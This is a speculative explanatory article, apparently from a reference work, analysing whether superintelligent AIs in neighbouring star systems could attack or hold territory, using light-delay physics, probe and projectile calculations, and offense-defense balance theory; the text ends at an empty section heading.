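# Offense, Defense and Territory Between Superintelligent AIs in Different Star Systems

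## The setting: superintelligent AIs, probes and the speed of light

Conflict between artificial intelligences in different star systems is a speculative subject that draws on physics, strategic theory and futures research. Superintelligent AIs are systems far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, including engineering and strategy. Whether one such AI could drive another out of a star system it already held depends partly on whether the time light takes to travel between stars gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. It also matters whether the AIs would have any reason to fight while there were still empty systems to settle. Nobody has observed anything that bears directly on these questions, so the literature is small and consists mostly of calculation and argument.

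Suppose two AIs each run the industry of their own star system, and the systems are ten light-years apart. Each could send the other either a machine that lands and builds or a projectile that destroys by impact. Each sees the other's star as it was ten years earlier. Anything an AI launches based on that view takes at least another ten years to arrive, so the information used to aim it is at least twenty years old by then. The defender, however, gets little warning of a weapon travelling at nearly light speed, because the weapon arrives soon after the light from its launch. Writers on the subject disagree about whether the attacker's outdated information or the defender's short warning matters more.

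### Light-years and three distances

A light-year is the distance light travels in one year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal needs at least one year to cross each light-year. NASA's *What Is a Light-Year?* describes looking through a telescope as looking back in time, because the light from distant objects left them long ago.

Human spacecraft travel at a tiny fraction of the speed of light. NASA launched Voyager 1 in 1977, and it reached one light-day from Earth 49 years later, on 18 November 2026. According to Rediff's *At 1 light day away, Voyager 1 has gone where nothing has* (2026), the craft will not pass near another star for about 40,000 years, and will then be about 1.7 light-years from it. At its present speed of 17 kilometres per second, Voyager 1 would take about 176,000 years to travel ten light-years, compared with 20 years for a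 craft at half the speed of light.

Voyager 1 also shows how delay limits control. Its engineers wait two days for the answer to any command, and IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that this wait is slowing their search for a fault that cut off the probe's data in November 2026. The two AIs would wait twenty years for an answer. Neither could steer a distant probe or garrison remotely, so anything they sent would have to make its own decisions.

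How much this matters depends on distance. The table gives one-way light times. The figures for the solar system and the nearest star come from NASA, and the figure for Andromeda, a large neighbouring galaxy, comes from a talk by Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

| Distance | Example | Light time, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one planetary system | Sun to Earth | 8.3 minutes |
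| | Sun to Jupiter | 43 minutes |
| | Earth to the far edge of the Oort Cloud, the Sun's outermost comets | 1.87 years |
| Between stars | Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.25 years |
| | The two AIs above | 10 years |
| Between galaxies | Milky Way to Andromeda | 2.5 million years |

Ten light-years is about 120,000 times the distance from the Sun to Jupiter, and Andromeda is 250,000 times farther away than that. An argument about supply lines or stale targeting data can therefore be decisive between galaxies but weak between neighbouring stars. The best-developed analysis is about galaxies.

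### Probes, swarms and projectiles

An AI can send a self-replicating probe to another star instead of an army or a city. Such a probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, and an industrial base, from whatever matter it finds. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) distinguish the replicator, which does the building, from the rest of the probe, which delivers it. They take 500 tons, from a cautious 1980 design, as an upper limit for the replicator's mass, and 30 grams as their working figure. To support such a small figure, they point to the acorn, which weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a large factory that makes more acorns. Their replicator would most likely land on an asteroid, spread out its first solar collectors and start extracting material.

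Getting up to speed is the easy half. A fixed launcher in the home system, such as a long electromagnetic gun, can do that without the probe carrying any fuel. Stopping is harder because nobody at the other end has built a brake. If the probe uses a rocket, the relation between its speed v and its fuel is

v = c · tanh[(u/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

where c is the speed of light, u the effective speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass before braking and m₁ the mass left afterwards. For a fusion rocket Armstrong and Sandberg put u at about 0.084c. To stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light then takes a probe of 20 kilograms. From 80% of light speed it takes 13.6 tonnes, and from 99% more than a billion tonnes. Antimatter would bring the last figure down to about three kilograms, if anyone could make and store enough of it. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging on the magnetic field of the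 destination, might avoid much of the fuel; Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out to stay conservative.

Once the replicator has landed, its obvious source of power is the star. A Dyson swarm is a large set of collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Armstrong and Sandberg describe building a swarm from the planet Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels powers the first launches of rock into space, where it is made into collectors that power further launches. Even if each batch of rock takes five years to become working collectors, they calculate that the process would use up the whole planet in about 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. A system could therefore go from almost no power to full power within decades, far less time than many voyages between stars would take.

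The Kardashev scale sorts civilisations by the power they use. A type II, or star-scale, civilisation uses the entire output of a star, and a type III, or galaxy-scale, civilisation uses that of a galaxy. The two AIs ten light-years apart are star-scale.

A relativistic projectile, often called a relativistic kill vehicle or RKV, is an object thrown at a large fraction of light speed that destroys by impact. It needs neither brakes nor a swarm at its destination. Its energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, a paper on deterrence between stars, tabulated this energy for a one-tonne projectile. At a tenth of light speed, it is about 0.1 gigatons of TNT equivalent, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear explosion. At half light speed it is 3.3 gigatons, so two tonnes would exceed the yield of the world's nuclear stockpile,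 which he puts at 6.5 gigatons. At 99% of light speed it is 131 gigatons. A settling probe that skips its braking burn is also such a weapon, which is one reason a rival may find it hard to tell peaceful expansion from attack.

### What the physics leaves out

Most of the argument also assumes technological maturity, the state in which nearly every technology that physics allows has been developed. Two mature rivals have the same tools, and neither can count on a secret invention, so any advantage comes from position, preparation, and the matter and energy each can use.

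The usual rules also exclude faster-than-light travel, wormholes and time machines. Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) warns that its conclusions can't be relied on if any of these is possible. Korhonen thinks his case against surprise attacks would hold even if the rules were loosened considerably, though the light-speed limit strengthens it. Millidge seems closer to right on questions of territory, where nearly every argument depends on travel time. A broader problem is that lasers, rockets and fast metal projectiles are the weapons people today can imagine. A mature AI might fight with something nobody has thought of, and we can't estimate how likely that is.

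### Why the rivals are AIs

Intelligent machines are better suited to interstellar travel than biological beings. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021), a paper on the search for alien civilisations, notes that such machines need no food, water or sleep, only an energy source and some shielding against radiation and small meteoroids. A century in transit is therefore not a great obstacle for them. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe's payload can stay inert while the probe coasts, so a longer trip mainly means a longer wait.

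AIs are also easy to transport and copy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the software and blueprints for a replicator would fit in storage weighing little more than a few grams. Anyone who has one AI that is good at strategy can put a copy of it on every probe, and can send more copies at the speed of light once there is a receiver at the destination.

The case for fixed goals is weaker. An exact copy of an AI's software keeps the same goals, so an AI that set out to hold a region of space might still have that goal after ten thousand years, when a human colony would have changed its mind many times. This is conjecture, because an AI that keeps learning could change its goals, and copies that have worked apart for centuries could become rivals. Korhonen expects colonies to make their own decisions about war if travel and communication stay difficult, and he applies his argument to a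 colony and its home world as well as to two alien species.

Perfect copying of the hardware is also an assumption. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small inaccuracies in the components build up from one generation of probes to the next until the line breaks down. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues on different grounds that spreading widely might be almost as hard for probes as for living species. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme is less vulnerable to these errors than most, since each system launches probes at a great many stars at once and two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star in a galaxy. But each landing still starts a long run of local copying, which could also introduce errors. Even in Kowald's account, every civilisation keeps a small sphere of working probes around it, which may be enough for two neighbours ten light-years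 apart to meet.

### How the question arose

Fiction explored space warfare first. Larry Niven's story "The Warriors" (1966) introduced a rule that enthusiasts still repeat, that a rocket drive is as good a weapon as it is a drive. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, humans wipe out an alien species because they are afraid to wait for its next invasion. The essay *Colder Wars* starts from both works and argues that real space warfare would favour the first strike even more than Card supposed.

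Scientists studied self-copying probes as part of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that probes moving at a tenth of light speed could fill the galaxy in about 200 million years, and that their absence here means there is nobody else. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts Carl Sagan and William Newman's objection that unchecked copying would turn the galaxy's entire mass into probes within two million years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites earlier studies that estimate probes would take 4 million to 300 million years to fill the galaxy. All of these times are short compared with the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

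Discussion of war in this literature began with a practical worry about whether humanity should advertise its presence. Some feared a "dark forest", in which every civilisation hides from or kills every other out of fear. Korhonen wrote his 2013 paper in reply to such concerns, and knew of no earlier analysis of a preventive strike meant to eliminate a competitor. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) still described the world's interstellar military theorists as a "handful". Some of the work it covers is about war inside one planetary system, such as Charles Cockell's argument that fragile habitats would deter their owners from fighting.

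Longtermists, who hold that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, had a different concern, which was who ends up with the stars. A reading list from 80,000 Hours includes Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons", on the evolutionary strategies of competing colonisers, and a game-theoretic paper by Sandberg and Armstrong on deadly probes. A 2013 calculation by Armstrong and Sandberg made the matter seem less remote by estimating that sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

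In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Millidge asked directly whether space favours the defender and concluded that it strongly does between galaxies. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) brought the essay to more readers in May. Wiblin based his talk on the essay and called the literature on such weapons "tiny".

### Calculation, analogy and thought experiment

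Calculation is the strongest support available for claims about these technologies. Armstrong and Sandberg use a method they call exploratory engineering, which means working out which machines are compatible with known physics and could plausibly be built in the future. They admit that the first condition is much easier to meet than the second. Nobody disputes the energy of a one-tonne projectile at half the speed of light, but the formula for it does not establish whether anyone can build a launcher that hits a target ten light-years away.

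Arguments from analogy are shakier. Korhonen and *Colder Wars* both reason from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union but reach opposite conclusions. Korhonen finds a preventive strike too dangerous because survivors may hit back, while *Colder Wars* finds one nearly certain, partly because the victim may never learn who attacked. Since both start from the same precedent, their conclusions must depend mostly on other assumptions. Korhonen also concedes that we know next to nothing about how aliens would reason, and the same is true of superintelligences.

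Millidge's essay is a thought experiment that works through a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda weapon by weapon. He warns at the start that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about particulars. Such an exercise is good for finding the quantities that matter, but it can only include the weapons its author thought of. *Colder Wars* repeats Hanson's warning that more detail does not make a projection more likely to be true. That warning applies to all work of this kind, including *Colder Wars* itself.

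Such work cannot show what a superintelligence would want. An attack that uses a hundred times the resources it gains would deter an AI that weighs losses against gains, but not one that hates its neighbour. No one can say how often such wars happen either, because none have been observed, and the absence of visible battles is consistent with peaceful neighbours, hidden neighbours or no neighbours at all.

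## What it means to hold territory, and for attack or defense to dominate

Whether one AI could drive another out of a star system depends partly on what the other AI has there. It might only have claimed the system, that is, announced that the system belongs to it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on events that could shape the very long-run future, considers several ways of allocating such claims: finders keepers, an auction, or some agreed rule. An AI can make a claim with just a radio message, so it loses very little if rivals ignore the claim.

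An AI occupies a system when it has machines there, even a single replicator on an asteroid. A rival's replicator could land on a different asteroid the next day, and then both AIs would occupy the system, with neither able to stop the other.

Control is the ability to keep others from using the system. It takes sensors, weapons and a lot of energy, so it comes later than occupation, perhaps decades later if industry grows at the rate Armstrong and Sandberg calculate. Control can also be partial. An AI might be able to stop a single probe but not ten thousand, or might control the planets but not the comets. The outer edge of the Sun's comet cloud is about 118,000 times farther from the Sun than Earth is, so a sphere at that distance has 14 billion times the area of one at Earth's orbit. An intruder could mine a comet there for almost two years before the light from its work reached the inner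 planets. For most purposes, controlling the star and planets is enough, because nearly all the energy and matter are there.

### Taking, destroying and denying

Attackers can have different goals. One may want to take the system's energy and matter. Another may only want to destroy what its rival has built, or to stop the rival from using the system, whether or not anyone else can use it. These goals can require very different resources, so a star system can be hard to take but easy to destroy. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a balance between offense and defense exists only relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

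Taking a neighbouring star system is harder than striking it because of what the attacker has to do on arrival, not because of the energy needed for the journey. A one-tonne projectile at half the speed of light carries less energy than the Sun gives off in a ten-millionth of a second. A 20-kilogram settling probe at the same speed carries a fiftieth as much as the projectile, so it takes less energy to send, even if the launcher wastes most of its energy. But once the probe arrives, it has to build an industry next to a hostile one that already has the star's whole output. A projectile only has to hit something, although that may be hard enough from ten light-years away.

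Destroying a swarm may not deny the system to others permanently, because the star and the swarm's debris remain. If one replicator survives among the comets, it could build a new swarm within decades, by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. An attacker ten light-years away that waited to see the regrowth could not hit it until at least twenty years after it began. To deny the system permanently, the attacker would have to keep firing on a schedule or keep machines nearby. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest-energy state of space that would spread at nearly light speed, would deny the system to everyone forever, including the attacker.

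### Where the idea of a balance comes from

The offense-defense balance comes from the study of war between states. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that would all prefer peace still arm against each other. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage, and on whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

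By his definition, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Treating destruction and capture as parts of the same task is reasonable for land war, because an army that has beaten its opponent can usually occupy the territory. It makes less sense between star systems, where an attacker might wreck a swarm from ten light-years away but have no forces there to occupy the system.

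Jervis thought distance and barriers usually help the defender. If all states were self-sufficient islands, he wrote, a small army and modest shore defenses would be enough to repel an invasion, because attackers can cross the water only a few at a time and are vulnerable on the way. Star systems are about as close to self-sufficient islands as anything could be. But a defender can sink a troopship in mid-ocean, whereas a probe between the stars spends most of its trip where nobody is waiting to shoot at it, so most of the danger comes at the end.

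Jervis quotes the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis was more hopeful about telling the two apart. He described a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep others out but can't enter their land, such as a fort. Short-range interceptors that can't leave their own star system would fit this description, but a launcher would not, because it can send projectiles as well as settlers. Jervis also observed that states find a neighbour's new transport links more alarming when the links have no commercial use. By the same reasoning, a launcher would seem fairly harmless while there were empty systems nearby to settle, and much more threatening once they were all occupied.

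*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the ratio is 3. A holding is defense-dominant when the ratio is above one and offense-dominant when it is below one.

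Some writers use these terms differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's cost by the attacker's, so a larger number means an easier attack. The political scientist Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he calls a situation offense-dominant when conquest is easier than usual. Two writers could therefore agree on the cost ratio between two stars but disagree about whether to call it offense-dominant.

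### How much security a given ratio buys

Suppose a star system is worth V, its owner has spent D on defending it, and an attacker must spend k times D to take it, where k is the cost ratio. Conquest for gain pays as long as

V > kD

so it stops paying only when D exceeds V/k. The table shows how much the owner has to spend.

| Cost ratio k | Defense needed, as a share of the system's value |
|---|---|
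| 0.5 | 200% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

A system with a ratio of 1.2 is defense-dominant by definition, but its owner has to spend over four fifths of what the system is worth to make it unprofitable to conquer. At a ratio of 10, the owner has to spend a tenth. Forethought's argument that whoever gets star systems first could keep them indefinitely is about systems that are *strongly* defense-dominant. The strength of the advantage matters because an owner with only a slight one would have to use most of the system's value to keep it safe.

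*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few arms are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when neither offense nor defense has a large advantage, since deterrence then takes a lot of arms and any war is large. A large offensive advantage is less bad because wars, though likely, tend to be quick and small. It's doubtful that this last result applies to AIs, because even a quick war could destroy the loser.

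A problem with the simple model is that V depends heavily on how patient the attacker is. Suppose the attacker cares 1% less about each year than about the year before. It then values a star's future at roughly 100 years of output, and at a ratio of 10 the owner needs defenses worth ten years of output to deter it, which seems manageable. But an AI that cares equally about every year would count all of the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, and the owner would need defenses worth 500 million years of output, more than anyone could have saved. For a rival this patient, conquest is nearly always worthwhile if it can be done, so the owner's safety depends on whether the rival has the resources to attack at all.

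The same fractions also give the share of output a defender needs to commit. Suppose two systems have equal output, and one AI puts everything it produces into preparing an attack. If an attacker needs k times the defender's resources to win, the other AI can keep up by putting 1/k of its output into defense, which is 10% when k is 10 and 83% when k is 1.2.

### What if the rivals aren't equal?

That calculation assumes the rivals are equal, which seems to settle the answer in advance, because any ratio above one then gives the defender a way to hold out. Some measures of the offense-defense balance also assume equality. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite one from Van Evera, the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources.

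So let the attacker command n systems, each with the same output as the defender's one. If the attacker puts a share a of its output into the war, the defender has to spend a share of at least

n · a / k

If the attacking systems commit all their output and the ratio is 10, the defender needs to use 10% of its output to hold off one system, 50% to hold off five and 100% to hold off ten. It loses to eleven even if it uses all its output. At a ratio of 1.2, two systems can beat it.

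No finite ratio of the attacker's required resources to the defender's protects a lone system from a large enough empire. But the ratio still matters, because it is the number of systems an attacker must fully commit to beat one system that is fully committed to defense. If the ratio were 1,000, and neighbouring systems were about five light-years apart, the attacker would need all the systems in a ball about 60 light-years across. Shots from the far side of the ball would take some 60 years to reach a target on the near side, a delay that a patient AI could plan around. Combining the forces of several galaxies would take millions of years.

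Being larger also doesn't reduce the resources an empire needs for each conquest. The attacker in the earlier example values a system at 100 years of output and must spend 10 times as much as the defender to take it. If each neighbour has defenses worth five years of output, every conquest uses up 50 years of output and gains 100, so the empire can grow by conquering them one at a time. If the defenses are worth 20 years, every conquest uses up 200 and the empire gets poorer as it expands. This assumes that the whole attacking force is lost each time. If half of it survives and can move on to the next system, each conquest uses up half as much, and the neighbours need twice the defenses to make the campaign unprofitable.

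### The ratio changes as both sides invest

So far k has been a constant for convenience, but it probably isn't one. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border is less than half as good as a complete one, because the attacker can go around it. They think this helps explain the fall of France in 1940, when Germany went around the Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts, which did not cover the Belgian frontier.

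They work this out in a model of a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly over every point on the front. The attacker packs its force into a few points, up to the limit that can usefully fight in one place. At each point it loses some multiple of the force it meets, and the rest gets through. In their illustration there are ten points and the multiple is two. Measuring force in units of the most that fits at one point, a defender with a force of 2 has 0.2 at each point. An attacker that sends a full unit to one point gets 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 through. If it sends another 0.8 to a second point, it gets a further 0.4 through, so it has spent 1.8 to get one unit across the line. Repeating the calculation for other defending forces gives:

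| Defender's force | Force needed to get one unit through | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | No force is enough | None |

More defense always increases the force an attacker needs. But the force needed relative to the defender's first falls, because the attacker can concentrate its force and the defender can't, and then rises once the defender is strong everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of hacking, where each side searches independently for flaws in the defender's software. If there are ten flaws and equal effort leads each side to find one, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. This number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, and falls to zero when each finds all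 ten.

This suggests that a half-developed star system might be a better target than a mature one, relative to what its owner has spent. The second half of the curve is less certain to apply, for two reasons. In the invasion model, the advantage swings back to defense because crowding limits how much force an attacker can use at one point. Space has a lot of room, so a star system may reach this stage very late or never. Garfinkel and Dafoe also doubt that missile defense meets the conditions for the pattern, though they think defense against drone swarms might. A relativistic projectile is much more like a missile than an army, while a fleet of small landing probes is arguably closer to a drone swarm. Heavy investment might therefore protect a system against capture but do much less against destruction.

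### Striking first is a separate question

Jervis distinguished two questions about the offense-defense balance. The first is how much defense it takes to offset a given amount of attack. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating the second as a separate concept, first-strike advantage, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. Cases that Jervis discusses show that the answers to the two questions can occur in any combination.

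| | Striking first pays | Striking first doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is cheaper than protection** | Nuclear bombers and missiles in unprotected bases: neither side can shield its cities, but the one that fires first may destroy the other's weapons on the ground | Nuclear missiles on submarines: neither side can shield its cities, but the victim's submarines survive and retaliate |
| **Protection is cheaper than attack** | The Western Front in 1914: Germany seized part of France early, and strong defenses then made it hard to push out | The British and German navies in 1914: mines, submarines and coastal forts kept both fleets safe, so each prepared to defend |

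In the German case, strong defenses helped the aggressor because it could build them quickly on land it had just taken. Something similar could happen if two AIs both had machines in a half-built system between their home stars. Whichever AI destroyed the other's machines first would then have the defender's advantage, so a larger advantage would give each more reason to attack first.

Surprise can also reduce what an attacker spends without changing which side the cost ratio favours. Suppose a system's owner spends D on defenses, and taking the system would normally cost 10D. If a surprise strike that uses few resources destroys 60% of the defenses before they can respond, overcoming the rest costs 4D. The attacker saves more than half, but the system is still defense-dominant because taking it costs more than its owner spent on defending it.

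According to Jervis, the pressure to strike depends on where a weapon is vulnerable. If an enemy can destroy a missile in its base, the owner has to use it early or perhaps not at all, but there is no reason to rush if the missile is easy to destroy only after launch. An AI whose only launcher sits in a known orbit would be under pressure to fire early, while one with a hundred launchers hidden among its comets could wait to identify an approaching object.

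The same goes for the AI itself. Jervis thought states could be calmer than individuals because states are harder to destroy. He quoted Adam Smith, who told a friend worried that war would ruin England that there is "a great deal of ruin in a nation". An AI that exists in a single system is like the individual, because one successful strike could destroy it. An AI with copies in twenty systems could lose one to a surprise attack, work out what had happened, and respond from the other nineteen.

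## How light delay affects aim and warning

A surprise attack is dangerous only if the attacker can hit something important before the target reacts. Because of light delay, the attacker's aim gets worse with the square of the distance, while the target's warning time grows only in proportion to the distance.

### Aiming with an old picture

Suppose an AI fires a laser at a habitat a distance L away. Its picture of the habitat is L/c old when it fires, where c is the speed of light, and 2L/c old when the beam lands. If the habitat has spent that time accelerating at a rate a, in a direction the attacker couldn't predict, the beam misses by

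½ · a · (2L/c)²

The force needed to hold up a 100-kilogram weight on Earth would accelerate a million-tonne habitat at a millionth of a metre per second squared, about a ten-millionth of the gravity at Earth's surface. If an attacker fires from ten light-years away, its information about the habitat is 20 years old when the beam arrives. By then, this acceleration has put the habitat about 200 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it, or 1.3 times the distance from the Sun to Earth. From one light-hour away, somewhat farther than Jupiter is from the Sun, the information is two hours old and the habitat is only 26 metres from its expected position, so most beams would still hit it.

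Dodging like this uses very little fuel. The habitat changes its speed by 630 metres per second over the 20 years. With the fusion exhaust that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for their probes, that takes about 25 grams of fuel per tonne of habitat.

In practice the miss could be smaller. If the habitat pushed in one direction for decades, the attacker could watch the early years of the push and extrapolate. If it picked a new direction at random every month, it would typically end up about 0.1 AU from its expected position. A star's gravity also restricts where a habitat in orbit can go. At Earth's distance from the Sun, 20 years of the same thrust could put the habitat anywhere along its orbit but could change the orbit's radius by only about 4%, so the attacker would still know roughly which orbit to target.

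*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, accepts the argument about delay but points out that an attacker doesn't need to see a target live if it can predict the target's path. The target's movements therefore have to be random. If the attacker were a copy of the same AI, it might even work out which course the target would choose, so the target would do better to base its choice on something like radioactive decay.

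### What can dodge and what can't

An attacker can aim ahead of a moving star because its drift is steady. A star drifting sideways at 20 kilometres per second covers 84 AU in 20 years. *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (2016), a paper on detecting other civilisations, notes that a star will have left its observed position by the time a transmission reaches it, and that senders might broaden their beams to allow for this. Even an AI that turned all of the Sun's light into thrust in one direction would shift the Sun only about 130 kilometres from its predicted path in 20 years.

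Even if a planet moves predictably, hitting it with a narrow beam takes precise measurement. If the planet is Earth-sized and the beam lands 20 years after the attacker last saw it, the attacker needs to know its sideways speed to within about a centimetre per second. This is probably not a serious obstacle for a mature AI. Millidge, in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, estimates that an array of telescopes 100 AU across could make out details one kilometre wide in Andromeda. At ten light-years, an array about 60,000 kilometres across could make out details of the same size, though the attacker would be seeing its neighbour as it was ten years earlier.

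Earth's position is easy to predict 20 years ahead. Wiblin describes its orbit as predictable billions of years ahead, which is probably too strong, because the planets disturb one another's orbits enough to make their positions impossible to forecast over such periods. A defender might still be able to move the planet out of the way. Shifting Earth by its own radius in 20 years would take a steady force of about 190 trillion newtons, which a rocket with the same fusion exhaust could supply using about a 160,000th of the Sun's output. A star-scale AI might manage that, if it hadn't already dismantled the planet for materials.

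In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anders Sandberg, who co-authored the probe calculations, ranked targets by how hard they are to hit. A planet is very vulnerable because everyone knows where it will be. A habitat orbiting the planet is harder to hit because it makes small corrections to its orbit, and a projectile could miss if the habitat were 100 metres from its expected position. (A habitat accelerating at a millionth of a metre per second squared would move 100 metres in about four hours.) A spacecraft that can manoeuvre freely is the hardest to hit.

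Like a planet, a Dyson swarm has to stay around its star, so an attacker firing at a complete swarm can't miss it. But each shot hits only the collectors in its path, and the others can keep changing their orbits.

High speed alone doesn't protect a target. Reiss and Feng (2025) imagine civilisations that live aboard vessels moving at nearly light speed in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, and cite the vessels' vulnerability to destruction as a reason to fear rivals. Anything in such a vessel's path hits it with the energy of a relativistic projectile, so a fast vessel on a predictable course may be in more danger than a slow one that changes course unpredictably.

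### Using energy to make up for poor information

An attacker that doesn't know where its target is can fire at everywhere the target might be. Sandberg describes a trade-off between information and destructive energy, in which an attacker needs more energy the less it knows about its target's position.

Widening the beam works badly because it spreads the power too thinly. A beam carrying the Sun's entire output over a disc 1.3 AU in radius would deliver about 3 kilowatts per square metre, a little over twice the sunlight Earth receives. Sandberg says people in the target system would merely see a beautiful bright star.

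Sweeping a narrow beam across the same disc is much more dangerous. A billion joules per square metre is enough to boil away about a centimetre and a half of steel. An attacker that could turn sunlight into laser light without loss could deliver that much to the whole disc with just under four days of the Sun's output, hitting every habitat there no matter how it had dodged. A habitat with ten times the thrust could be anywhere in a disc with 100 times the area, which would take about a year to sweep.

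Spreading out helps the defender more. Sweeping all the space from the Sun to the far edge of its comet cloud would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 80 million years. Reiss and Feng put the Milky Way at about 87,400 light-years across. Sweeping all of it would take roughly 170 million years, even with the 10³⁵ watts that Millidge thinks a galaxy-scale attacker could focus on one place.

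So random movement alone protects a star-scale AI much less than it protects a galaxy-scale one. A rival willing to fire blindly for a few days could hit habitats that stay close to their star, but not those scattered among the comets. Millidge reaches a similar view without these figures. He thinks beams become "much more fearsome" when the delay is years or centuries, and that the defender keeps only a small advantage between neighbouring stars.

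### Projectiles that can steer

A projectile that can't steer is worse than a beam for hitting a moving target. At half the speed of light, a projectile takes 20 years to cross ten light-years, so the targeting information is 30 years old when the projectile arrives. The possible miss grows from 1.3 AU for a beam to 3 AU for the projectile.

But a projectile can carry sensors and thrusters. When it is a distance d from its target and moving at speed v, its sensors show the target as it was d/c ago, and it will arrive after d/v. The information will therefore be d/c + d/v old on impact, and this delay shrinks as the projectile approaches. For a projectile one light-day away at half the speed of light, the delay is three days. The habitat can move 34 kilometres in that time, and the projectile can correct for that by changing its sideways speed by about 20 centimetres per second.

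The projectile would have to make its large corrections earlier. Removing an error of 3 AU over the last ten years of flight requires a sideways speed of 1.4 kilometres per second, which is small compared with its forward speed of 150,000 kilometres per second. The habitat would keep dodging during those years, and the projectile would have to keep up. Since both use similar engines, neither seems to have a large advantage. Sandberg says that he hasn't worked out what the ultimate missile would be, and that even a mobile target might be in trouble if the attacker had inside information. A small probe hiding in the target's system could supply some by reporting the habitat's position to the approaching projectile with a delay of hours.

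### How much warning the target gets

A laser gives no warning, because news of it can't travel faster than the beam. Light from the launch of a projectile arrives after L/c and the projectile itself after L/v, which leaves the target

L · (1/v − 1/c)

A defender ten light-years away who sees the launch has 10 years of warning if the attack travels at half the speed of light, 1.1 years at 90% and 37 days at 99%. An attacker can therefore shorten the warning by using more energy. Going from 90% to 99% of light speed cuts the warning to an eleventh and takes 4.7 times as much energy for the same mass.

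Millidge and Wiblin both give a maximum warning of 250,000 years for a projectile fired from Andromeda at 90% of light speed, but the formula gives about 278,000 years. When light from the launch reaches the Milky Way, the projectile still has 250,000 light-years to go, which takes about 278,000 years at that speed. The difference doesn't affect their argument.

At short range it is easy to make a more serious mistake. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* gives a defender about 4,000 seconds to deal with a projectile at 90% of light speed that is one light-hour away. The projectile does need 4,000 seconds to arrive, but 3,600 of them pass before the defender sees it at that distance, so only 400 are left. (The same critique describes such a projectile as arriving before its own light, which is impossible.)

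These times also assume that the target notices. Korhonen roughly estimated that a telescope like Hubble could detect the heat of a fusion-powered probe heading for Earth at 12% of light speed when it was 10 to 20 AU away, which he translated into 12 to 24 hours of warning. Subtracting the light delay leaves 10 to 20 hours. If the probe were moving at 99% of light speed, detecting it at 20 AU would leave about 100 seconds. Korhonen also expects that a deliberate attacker would make the probe harder to see.

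Early warning depends on seeing the launch or having sensors far from home. Millidge thinks an attacking galaxy could partly hide its launches among its ordinary industrial activity, and a star-scale AI could presumably try the same. If an outpost one light-year from home noticed a projectile going past and sent a warning, the message would arrive a year before a projectile at half the speed of light, 41 days before one at 90%, and less than four days before one at 99%. Gwern, who wrote *Colder Wars*, doubts that anyone in space would see an attack early enough to respond.

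Even a short warning helps a target avoid a projectile that can't steer. A habitat under gentle thrust can move about 5,000 kilometres in 37 days. If the projectile can steer, the defender would probably also have to deflect it with lasers.

### Waiting for news and for help

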